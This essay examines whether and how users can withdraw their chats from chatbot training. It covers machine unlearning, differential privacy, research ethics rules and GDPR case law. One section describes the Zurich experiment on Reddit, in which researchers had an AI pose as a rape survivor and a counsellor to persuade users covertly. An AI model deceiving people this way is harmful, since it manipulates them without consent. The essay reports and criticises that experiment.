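Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The only method certain to work is to retrain the model without that data, which is far too expensive to do whenever someone changes their mind. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper version in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into portions, trains a separate small model on each and combines their predictions. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. However, combined small models, each trained on a fraction of the data, tend to be less capable than one large model trained on all of it, and developers don't usually build chatbots this way.

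Most researchers therefore look for ways to edit a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never seen the data. *MUSE* (2024), by Weijia Shi and colleagues, tested eight methods of making models forget news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced the models' ability to recite the text or answer questions about it. But with all but one, an outsider could still find strong signs of whether a passage had been in the training data, and the models often became worse at other tasks. The methods also handled repeated requests to remove data poorly, and a company with millions of users would receive many such requests.

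Some of the apparent forgetting is also easy to reverse. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models after unlearning and found that those trained to stay useful still had, on average, 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers stored the weights with less numerical precision, a routine way to reduce the computing resources needed to run a model, the figure rose to 83 percent because the information was still in the model.

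In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues got a more promising result by training a partly scrambled copy of a model on the outputs of one that had undergone unlearning. The copy learned the useful behaviour and left much of the hidden knowledge behind. At its strongest setting, the method was about as hard to reverse as retraining without the data, and it used 60 to 80 percent as much computation. That is an improvement on small test problems, but still a huge amount of computation for one user's request.

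All these experiments deal with knowledge that a researcher can test, for example by asking a model to continue a page of Harry Potter. Irene's thumbs-down taught the model no fact, and at most made it very slightly less likely to mention pharmacists. To check that this influence was gone, someone would need to know how the model would have behaved without her feedback. Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete entire models, which avoids the problem but isn't a reasonable way to honour one person's withdrawal.

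### Limiting one person's influence in advance

Differential privacy avoids some of the need for unlearning by making sure that no individual's data matters much to begin with. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one includes Irene's data and the other doesn't. A randomised training procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results S,

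P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The developer chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger protection. If ε = 1, then e^ε is about 2.7. Suppose that without Irene's data there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with a model that names her clinic when someone asks about dizziness. Including her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the limit would be about 1.1 in 1,000.

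To achieve this in training, a developer usually caps how much any one person's data can change the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. The cap has to cover all of a person's data together, not each conversation separately. If each conversation has its own guarantee of ε = 1 and Irene contributes ten, the limit for all ten together is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to give her meaningful protection.

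Google uses differential privacy in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which learns from what people type to predict their next word. In 2024 it reported that more than 30 of Gboard's language models had guarantees covering each user's data, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69 and a tiny allowance for failure. Apart from that allowance, one user's data can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most 2.7 at the lowest ε and about 880,000 at the highest. These are worst-case limits, and the actual risk is normally much lower, but users who are told that a company uses differential privacy learn very little about their protection unless they are also told ε.

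A keyboard model is also far smaller than a chatbot. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, under differential privacy and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Performance suffers because the noise needed to hide individuals also obscures some of what the developer wants the model to learn.

A low ε would be a good substitute for Irene's ability to withdraw, because if the model would have been almost the same without her conversations, she has little to take back. It would do less for her son-in-law, because private information in language rarely belongs to one contributor, as Hannah Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2022. Irene, her daughter and a worried neighbour might each tell a chatbot about his drinking, and a guarantee that covers one user at a time doesn't limit what a model learns from all three.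 A low ε wouldn't have prevented the image leak either, because limiting what a model learns doesn't protect the files it learned from.

Differential privacy also does little for Tomas. In the invented example, the company learned from 740 people, of whom 540 liked brief answers. If one of the 540 withdraws, the share in favour of brevity falls from 72.97 percent to 72.94. Differential privacy is designed to hide a difference that small while preserving the overall result. Dwork illustrates this with a study showing that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise because of the study, but it would have risen whether or not he took part, so differential privacy doesn't count this as a harm to his privacy. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could learn from users' impatience to stop mentioning pharmacists, even if each of those users had a strong differential privacy guarantee.

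It would at least stop a very small group from having a large effect. If only five people have ever discussed a particular drug with the chatbot, the cap and the noise would make it hard for their bad moods to change its advice. But if they were right that its advice about the drug was dangerous, the model would probably not learn that from them either. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that training with differential privacy reduced accuracy most for groups that were already scarce in the data.

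## What would research ethics require?

If a university team with a federal grant wanted to study how people like Irene react to a chatbot's medical advice, it would normally have to submit its plan to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people. The IRB would decide whether the researchers needed each person's informed consent and what they had to disclose. A chatbot company can train on the same conversations without any such review. The research rules mostly don't bind companies, but they are a useful test of a training pop-up because they also deal with people contributing to something that mainly benefits others.

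### The Belmont Report

The American rules grew out of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, government doctors observed poor Black men with syphilis and withheld effective treatment from them. Congress set up a national commission in 1974, and in 1979 the commission published the Belmont Report, now available from the US Department of Health and Human Services as *Read the Belmont Report*.

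The commission based research ethics on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves if they can, and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the best balance of benefits and risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so researchers shouldn't choose people just because they are easy to reach or manipulate. AI companies do something similar when they train by default on consumers' chats but not on those of business customers, who can negotiate, although the burden is far lighter than in a medical trial.

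The commission also separated research from practice. A doctor's practice aims solely to help a particular patient, while research aims at knowledge that applies more widely. Answering Irene's question resembles practice, but when the company trains on it, she is more like a research volunteer, because she already has her answer and any benefit goes to later users. The commission thought volunteers might want to know considerably more about the risks than patients do, since they don't need to take those risks for their own care. A company that tells Irene it is "improving the service" hides this difference by making the training sound like part of the help she asked for.

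### When the Common Rule applies

The Common Rule, a federal regulation, turns these principles into requirements. Its text, published in the government's online eCFR as *Protection of Human Subjects*, covers research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through an interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information a researcher uses.

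Most product work at AI companies falls outside the rule because no federal agency funds it or regulates it as research. Much of it also isn't research as the rule defines it, since a company that tests two versions of a chatbot usually wants to know which one to release. Han and colleagues' experiment, which rewarded Meta's chatbot for earning hearts from users, looks more like research because they published what they learned, but publication doesn't bring a privately funded study under the rule. However, many universities apply the rule to all their research on people, and Maryland requires anyone who does such research in the state to follow it.

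The rule is also less strict about data than its reputation suggests. It doesn't cover research on information that researchers can't readily link to a person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Researchers who start with identifiable records can qualify for an exemption if they record the information without identifiers, don't contact the people and don't try to re-identify them. So even a university might study Irene's chat without her consent if it concealed her identity. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI is making re-identification easier, and asks whether the rule adequately protects people when researchers use their identifiable data to develop AI.

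### Testing a pop-up against the rule

When researchers need consent, Section 46.116 requires them to begin with a short account of the main reasons someone might or might not want to take part. They must use understandable language, give people time to consider and discuss the request, and minimise pressure. They may not ask anyone to give up legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence.

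Suppose a company shows Irene a pop-up asking to use her chats "to train and improve our models", which it says will make them safer and more helpful for everyone. The company tells her she can change the setting at any time and links to its privacy policy. The training switch is already on, and the "Accept" button also accepts new terms of service. The table compares this invented pop-up, which resembles real ones, with the nine basic elements of informed consent.

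| What researchers must tell people | In the pop-up? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That this is research, with its purpose, procedures and duration | Partly | The company mentions training, but not which kind or for how long |
| Reasonably foreseeable risks | Missing | Irene learns nothing about human reviewers, leaks or models that repeat personal details |
| Expected benefits to them or others | Met | The company promises safer and more helpful models |
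| Alternative procedures or treatments | Inapplicable | The company isn't offering her treatment |
| How far their records will stay confidential | Missing | She would have to open the privacy policy |
| Compensation and treatment for injuries | Inapplicable | Researchers need this only if the risk is more than minimal |
| Whom to contact with questions or about an injury | Missing | The company gives no contact |
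| That they can refuse or stop without penalty | Partly | She can change the setting, but the company doesn't tell her that refusing costs nothing |
| Whether researchers may reuse the data after removing identifiers | Missing | The company doesn't mention later uses |

The company fully provides only the element that encourages people to agree. A privacy policy might supply most of the others, but the rule requires researchers to present information in a way that helps people understand why they might refuse, and a link to the policy doesn't do that. Where appropriate, researchers must also cover additional elements, including the consequences of withdrawing. Irene would need to know that switching training off won't remove her chats from models the company has already trained.

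The "Accept" button also ties the request to a contract, which is a problem because consumer terms usually limit the company's liability. A researcher couldn't include such a limit in a consent form if it covered negligence.

### Broad consent for later uses

Researchers who collect data often can't say what later studies will use it for. Since its 2017 revision, the Common Rule has let them ask for broad consent to store identifiable information and use it in future research. Broad consent fits chatbot conversations fairly well because it covers information people originally gave for other purposes.

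Researchers must still explain the risks, benefits, confidentiality and right to refuse. They must also describe what information they will keep, for how long, whether they will share it and what types of research they might do. The description must be detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit that research. Researchers who don't plan to tell people about each study must warn them that they won't learn the details and "might have chosen not to consent" to some of them. A company that followed this model would have to tell Irene that it may train on her chats in ways she would have refused. This tells people how much they are giving up, though it doesn't answer the philosophical objections to open-ended consent.

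Under the Common Rule, if someone refuses broad consent, an IRB can't later waive the need for it. By contrast, AI companies can train on a conversation if a user who has opted out gives it a thumbs-down. To treat that rating as new consent under the rule, a company would have to tell users beforehand what a rating permits. Even after a refusal, though, the Common Rule lets researchers remove the identifiers and use the remaining data.

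### Could an IRB waive consent?

An IRB may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life or routine examinations. Training on a request for a recipe would easily meet that standard. Training on a conversation about an illness or a crime is harder to judge, because the user could lose their job if the conversation leaked.

The IRB must also find that the researchers couldn't practicably do the work without a waiver. This is the hardest condition for an AI company to meet, since it can ask every user with a pop-up, and Anthropic required users to opt in until 2025. The company could object that people who agree differ from those who refuse, so asking would distort the data. Researchers who use medical records make the same argument, and it has some force here, because people who value caution may be more likely to refuse. But the opt-out system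 companies already use has a similar problem, and so do ratings, which only a small minority of users give. The Belmont commission warned against confusing disclosure that would ruin the research with disclosure that "would simply inconvenience the investigator", and having fewer conversations to train on is usually an inconvenience.

If the researchers want identifiable information, they must show that they couldn't practicably work without it. A company rarely needs to know who Irene is, so it would have to remove whatever identifies her. The waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare, and where appropriate the researchers must inform them afterwards, which a company could easily do in the app.

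An IRB could reasonably waive consent for a count of how many programmers keep a model's edits. It would have much less reason to waive it for training on whole conversations, mainly because the company could ask users for their consent.

Even a strict IRB would do little for Tomas, who might get worse medical advice because of other people's ratings. Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they weigh. If a company used its findings to build a chatbot that mentions pharmacists less often, the IRB would probably have to ignore the effect on him. The Belmont commission recognised that research can also pose risks to society at large. There is a good reason for the narrower rule, though. An IRB can have as few as five members, and it has no public mandate to block research because it dislikes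 how the results might be used.

### Facebook's News Feed experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. Adam Kramer, a Facebook researcher, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University wanted to know whether emotions spread through a social network. For one group, the software hid some posts containing positive words; for another, it hid some containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the feed loaded. It stayed on the page of the friend who wrote it.

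People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, a drop of about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. The opposite happened when Facebook hid negative posts. The effects were tiny, but the researchers took them as evidence of emotional contagion.

The study, published in the journal PNAS in June 2014, claimed that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". But the version of the policy in force during the experiment didn't contain the word "research". According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly objected that people had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. Cornell's IRB had decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

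In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that it might not have followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook, according to Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, and both the company and the lead author apologised.

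Chiong (2014), in *Informed consent in social media research*, argued that clicking "Agree" on blanket terms plainly doesn't meet the Common Rule's requirements, such as a description of the study's purpose, duration and risks. Some defenders thought an IRB would have granted a waiver. Chiong doubted it, and noted that the researchers hadn't applied for one.

He also pointed out that Facebook constantly adjusts the News Feed, and that nobody would have complained if it had not published these results. Critics therefore scrutinise a company more closely when it publishes an experiment, although secret experiments probably carry greater risks for users and benefit society less. The same could happen with chatbots. Han and colleagues reported that one version of Meta's chatbot had become less helpful in their tests, and a company that published nothing would have avoided awkward questions about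 that result.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The comments were meant to change people's minds, and in some of them the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The researchers' instructions to this model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

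A faculty ethics committee reviewed the project in advance and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

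The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the experiment impossible. The Belmont commission allows researchers to withhold some information, but only if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they plan to debrief people where appropriate. It suggests telling people, when inviting them to join a study, that some features will remain secret until the end. The Zurich team didn't invite anyone. Training on chats involves no such deception, but AI companies have less excuse for poor disclosure, because training works whether or not users know about it.

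### The case against reviewing product tests

Ethicists disagreed about Facebook's News Feed experiment. Relias Media's *Special Report* describes a July 2014 response in *Nature*, led by the ethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer, which warned that harsh criticism could drive such experiments underground. Facebook has to filter the News Feed somehow, and an experiment is one way to find out whether a filter harms people.

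Meyer and colleagues found that people can object to an experiment even when they accept both of the options it compares. Their *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of the safety steps for inserting a catheter and could print them on the doctors' badges or on a poster. Participants mostly accepted either method, but more of them objected when the director randomly assigned patients to the two methods to find out which saved more lives.

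Giving each policy to half the patients seems no worse than giving one of them to everybody, particularly when only the experiment shows which works. But the finding that people object more to the experiment than to either policy may not apply to every kind of test. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than they disliked the worst policy being tested.

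Critics of wider review argue that it would protect no one from routine product changes. If a company needed approval to compare two chatbots but not to release either, it could avoid review by releasing the new one to everyone without a comparison. Users would face the same risks, and the company would learn less. The argument is persuasive for changes such as the length of answers. It wouldn't excuse the Zurich experiment, because pretending to be a rape survivor to win an argument is wrong whether or not it is part of a study.

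The argument also doesn't address Irene's main complaint, which may be that the company kept what she wrote about her health and trained on it, rather than that it compared two answers. Keeping and training on her messages would need the same justification even if the company had never run an experiment.

### When are people who supply data human subjects?

Even if the Common Rule applied to an AI company, the company could argue that the people who rate its answers are helping with the research and aren't its subjects. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines this question for crowdworkers, whom researchers pay online to write or label data. It cites a count of papers from leading language-processing conferences in which 703 papers used crowdworkers and only 14 of those mentioned IRB review or an exemption.

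Their answer depends on whether the data that researchers analyse is about the workers or merely comes from them. A worker who labels the verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence. Researchers often do this labelling themselves, and nobody considers them human subjects when they do, so the worker is more like an extra member of the team. The people in another project were human subjects, because researchers asked them to write seven truths and seven lies, then analysed how their deception varied with age and gender.

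Irene's thumbs-down is harder to classify. It might be only about the reply, as a student's opinion of the cafeteria menu is about the food. Kaushik and colleagues quote one college's guidance that interviews about cafeteria menus may not count as human-subjects research, though another university's much broader test would probably include them. But a reward model predicts what people will like, so the company is also learning its users' tastes. The personas that Jin and colleagues built from users' past conversations were plainly about those users.

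Irene's conversation also contains private facts about her health. If the company can identify her, using those facts in research is enough to make her a human subject, whatever her rating is about. Kaushik and colleagues would use employment law and labour standards to protect crowdworkers who aren't human subjects. Irene isn't a worker, so if she didn't count as a human subject, she would have neither kind of protection.

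Kaushik and colleagues also identify a loophole. One team can collect data from people and release it with an anonymous label for each person, and another team can then use the data to analyse those people. The two projects might not need IRB review, although a single team that did both would. Researchers have done this with crowdworkers, using other teams' datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written an example. Kaushik and colleagues propose that the rule should also cover researchers who collect and release such data, and that IRBs should consider related studies together.

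### Two projects that asked

Many of the experiments on learning from users' reactions use WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering free access to the chatbot in exchange. Each visitor first had to accept a user agreement. Under the agreement, the researchers might collect the conversation and technical details about the visitor's device, and use them for research, service improvement and product development. They might also publish the data or share it with third parties, and would keep it for as long as necessary. Visitors then had to confirm in a second pop-up: "By clicking 'OK', I agree that my data may be published or shared."

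This was much better than sharing by default, because nobody could contribute by overlooking a setting. The second pop-up also stated the most serious consequence in one sentence. But according to the researchers' summary, the agreement didn't cover the risks or explain how to withdraw. The service had no accounts, which helped people stay anonymous but would make it hard for anyone to prove that a conversation was theirs and ask for its removal.

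WildChat's researchers used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced internet addresses with codes. They acknowledge that someone could still use the codes and browser details to link one person's conversations. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that looking only for identifying details in WildChat conversations missed other sensitive information, such as people's sexual preferences and drug use.

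Free access was a modest reward, but it was probably worth more to some users than others. About 30 percent of users' internet addresses were in Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT. Those users had fewer ways to get the service without giving up their data. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they were happy to publish their chats, although this isn't coercion.

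WildChat also comes closer to falling under the Common Rule than ordinary product work does, because it received funding from DARPA, a US defence research agency. Zhao and colleagues describe reviews by the legal team at the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, rather than by an IRB.

Meta took a similar approach with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to American adults in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that users accepted terms allowing Meta to release selected conversations for research. The dataset contains only conversations that users had indicated they would share. About 31 percent of these users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta used the reactions to help train a new version. Paid judges rated 94.4 percent of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3 percent of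 the original's. A company can therefore get useful feedback from people who have agreed to share it.

BlenderBot's users also agreed not to include personal information. That is reasonable for a research demonstration, where people can talk about films or football. It wouldn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, because Irene couldn't have asked about her dizziness without mentioning her tablets.

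### Does WildChat's consent cover later training?

WildChat's users talked to OpenAI's models, and other researchers later used the users' complaints to train models from Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. The agreement's wording covers this, because it includes research, product development and sharing with third parties and doesn't limit the use to any particular model. People who agreed to let strangers read their conversations also have little reason to be surprised when researchers train models on those conversations.

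The Common Rule's test for broad consent is more demanding, because it is met only if a reasonable person would have expected this type of research. In 2023, a reasonable user could probably have expected researchers to study the conversations, and perhaps to train chatbots on them as examples. She is less likely to have expected them to treat a reaction such as "no, shorter please" as evidence of how an unrelated model should answer everyone. Few people outside the field knew this was possible, and Zhao and colleagues don't mention reactions in their summary of the agreement.

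The consent is therefore reasonably good for research on the text of the conversations and weaker for training on the reactions. It is weakest for the personas, since a user who agreed to publish her chats could still object to a researcher combining them into a profile of what she likes. The original team could have strengthened the consent by adding one sentence to the agreement saying that others might use people's reactions to train new models and infer their preferences.

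## Does European data protection law require consent?

European data protection law doesn't always require consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, forbids companies to use personal data without a legal basis, and consent is one of six. AI companies that train on Europeans' data often rely on another, legitimate interest, which doesn't require anyone to agree. That may be enough for a conversation about recipes, but Irene's question about her dizziness and her tablets also falls under a much stricter rule on health data.

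### What counts as consent

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, a company must be able to prove that it has the person's consent. It must also keep a written request for consent separate from other matters, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

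A switch that is already on can't meet this standard. The GDPR's preamble rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed this in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment. The case concerned a German lottery website that showed players a pre-ticked box allowing cookies. The court held that players who left the box ticked had not consented, partly because they might never have noticed it. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up had the same weakness because its training switch was already on.

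Leaving the box unticked by default would solve only part of the problem, because consent must also be specific. In 2013 the EU's data protection regulators advised that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague without more detail. "Improve the model for everyone" is not much more precise. Consent must also be freely given, so people should be able to refuse without detriment. Google would have some trouble showing this for Gemini, because users who refuse training can't keep new chats in their history.

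Nor would a thumbs-down count as consent unless the company told Irene at that moment what pressing it allows.

### Why companies choose another basis

A company would have difficulty justifying training as part of the service Irene signed up for. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract, but in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. A chatbot can answer Irene without anyone training a later model on her question. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already told OpenAI in April 2023 to stop relying on contract as its legal basis for training and to use either consent or legitimate interest instead.

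Legitimate interest suits companies better than consent because they can start with everyone's data and remove the data of people who object. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI providers often rely on legitimate interest for training, but that this use has been legally contested. To rely on it, a company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

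The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained how this test applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board set out what regulators should consider and left them to judge each case. It did not require consent for AI training or approve such training in general.

### Irene's chat under the three-step test

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, which rules out collecting data in case it proves useful one day. As an example of an interest that may qualify, the Board gives developing a conversational agent to assist users. A company that wants to improve its chatbot's answers to questions about medicines would easily pass this step.

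Necessity is harder to establish. The Board asks whether the processing would actually serve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would serve it as well. If the company can achieve the same result without personal data, using it isn't necessary. The company might have to remove the name of Irene's clinic, or keep her question and discard the rest of the conversation. It could also pay raters to judge invented conversations about dizziness, although these might miss problems that real patients raise.

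The company could also ask users before training on their conversations. In 2024 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Dutch tennis federation that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The court pointed out that the federation could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted sponsors to have their data. A chatbot company can ask more easily than the federation could, because its users keep opening its app.

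If being able to ask for consent always ruled out legitimate interest, however, companies could hardly ever rely on it with their own customers. A company can also argue, as it might to an institutional review board, that relying on volunteers would distort the data, but it should have to support that claim with evidence.

The last step is to weigh the company's interest against Irene's. She has an interest in keeping her symptoms private, which includes not having a contractor read about them or a model repeat them. The company can cite its own commercial interest and the benefits for other users, since the GDPR lets it count the interests of third parties.

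Much depends on what Irene could reasonably expect. The Board lists factors such as her relationship with the company, the nature of the service and the setting in which she shared the information. It warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean that people expect it. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, given the amount of data Meta processed, the serious effect on users and how little they could have expected the processing.

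The company can improve its position by taking precautions that the law doesn't already require. The Board's examples include removing or replacing identifying details, waiting for a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, and letting people opt out beforehand without giving a reason. If the company takes such precautions, a regulator could reasonably accept training on a recipe request or a bare thumbs-down. Training on the full text of a private conversation is harder to justify, even before the regulator considers its subject.

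Irene's son-in-law also has rights under this test because what she told the chatbot about his drinking is his personal data. The test weighs the company's interest against those of the people whose data it uses. Tomas is not one of them, so any worse advice he gets because of Irene's impatience may not count. He could even count in the company's favor, as one of the users a better chatbot would supposedly help.

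### The right to say no afterwards

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 gives people a right to object "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop processing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. The right is unconditional only for direct marketing. Irene might have to explain that the conversation concerns her health, and the company could in principle refuse.

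In practice, the training switches in ChatGPT and Claude are more generous, because users can turn them off without giving a reason. They also cast doubt on the exception for ratings. If Irene turns training off and later presses thumbs-down, the company would be using a conversation after she had objected. It could reply that using a switch it offers voluntarily isn't a formal objection under Article 21. But the article expressly lets users of online services object by automated means, and turning off training makes a user's wishes clear.

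The right to object is also an opt-out, so a person's data stays in the training set if they ignore the company's notice. The right is of little use to Irene's son-in-law, who doesn't know that the conversation took place. Objecting works best before training starts, since developers can't easily remove one conversation's influence from a finished model.

### The stricter rule for health data

Article 9 bans processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest isn't an exception, so a company needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Explicit consent is the obvious exception for a consumer chatbot. Another exception covers information that a person has manifestly made public, but it doesn't apply to Irene because she told only the chatbot.

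Irene's messages almost certainly count as health data, because she named her tablets and described a symptom. The Court of Justice interprets the category broadly. In 2024 it held that health data includes the details customers enter when they order medicines online from a pharmacy, even if the medicines need no prescription.

The rule on sensitive data is hard to apply to millions of conversations, because people can reveal sensitive details while discussing ordinary topics. Someone asking for a dinner menu might mention diabetes, and someone planning a trip might mention a pilgrimage. In the 2023 Meta case, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. A strict reading of that ruling would make it very hard to train on unfiltered chats without explicit consent.

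When a user mentions an illness in passing, companies can fairly argue that they weren't looking for that information and that no filter catches every mention. That argument is much weaker for a chatbot that people routinely ask about their health. Opinion 28/2024 doesn't settle the matter, because the Board left sensitive data outside its analysis.

### A fine annulled in Rome

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, came closest to testing OpenAI's legal basis. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million over ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had not shown it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data. It also accused the company of failing to report a data breach, give people adequate privacy information, check users' ages and carry out a publicity campaign the Garante had ordered.

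On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma, the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no lead regulator when the Garante opened its proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case over.

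The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and that the Irish regulator had jurisdiction only over continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It also thought the distinction would reverse the proper order of a case, because a judge would have to examine the nature of each violation before deciding which regulator could investigate it.

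OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, including one on its legal basis for training. The court accepted the first ground, so it did not rule on the others. The judgment therefore lifts the fine but doesn't establish that OpenAI's training was lawful. Even if the Garante had won, the case would not have established that OpenAI needed consent, because the Garante had charged it with failing to show that it had identified any legal basis in time.

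The Garante had already sent Ireland its files on the violations it considered ongoing, and other national regulators had also sent their files on OpenAI. The judgment doesn't record any Irish finding about the company's training, and transferring a file is not in itself a formal inquiry.

### Public posts on Facebook and X

The Higher Regional Court in Cologne considered legitimate interest in 2025, when a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked it to stop Meta from training its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Training was due to begin on 27 May, and the court refused the request on 23 May.

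The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that any less intrusive method would have been less effective. In weighing that interest against users' rights, they noted that the posts were already public. Meta had announced its plans and promised to remove details such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private.

The court also interpreted the ban on using sensitive data leniently. It held that when a post contained sensitive information about someone other than its author, the ban would apply only once that person asked Meta to remove the information. This solves the practical problem of stray remarks, but it requires the person to discover the post, which seems a poor fit for a rule that bans such processing unless an exception applies.

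The ruling is of limited help to companies that train on chats. It came from urgent proceedings in which the judges made only a preliminary assessment, and it depended heavily on the posts being public. Irene published nothing and, unlike someone who posts publicly, couldn't have been expected to foresee a wider audience.

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, which had used Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made that commitment permanent in September. The case then ended without a ruling on whether legitimate interest covered the training.

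Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for guidance, and the Board responded with Opinion 28/2024. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. The Commission secured a practical result for those posts, but no court decided whether X had needed its users' consent.

### A special article for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR that would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to show that the processing is necessary, balance their interests against those of the people whose data they use, and offer an unconditional right to object.

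EU laws of this kind normally need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Council at first resisted the new article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed it. Two EU data protection bodies had supported the idea if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

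Some governments objected to adding AI-specific rules to a law meant to apply to all technologies. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia warned that a special exception for sensitive data in AI could undermine the law's neutrality between technologies and fragment the law. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria and Estonia raised the same objection. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data.

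The Council then changed course. Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reported that new language in a 21 May draft suggested AI developers could rely on legitimate interest, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the same draft as deleting that basis. By September, Ireland, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, had proposed a version called Article 88bis. The member states adopted their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

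The table sets current law beside the two proposals. The last column follows Cornelißen's account of the Council's text.

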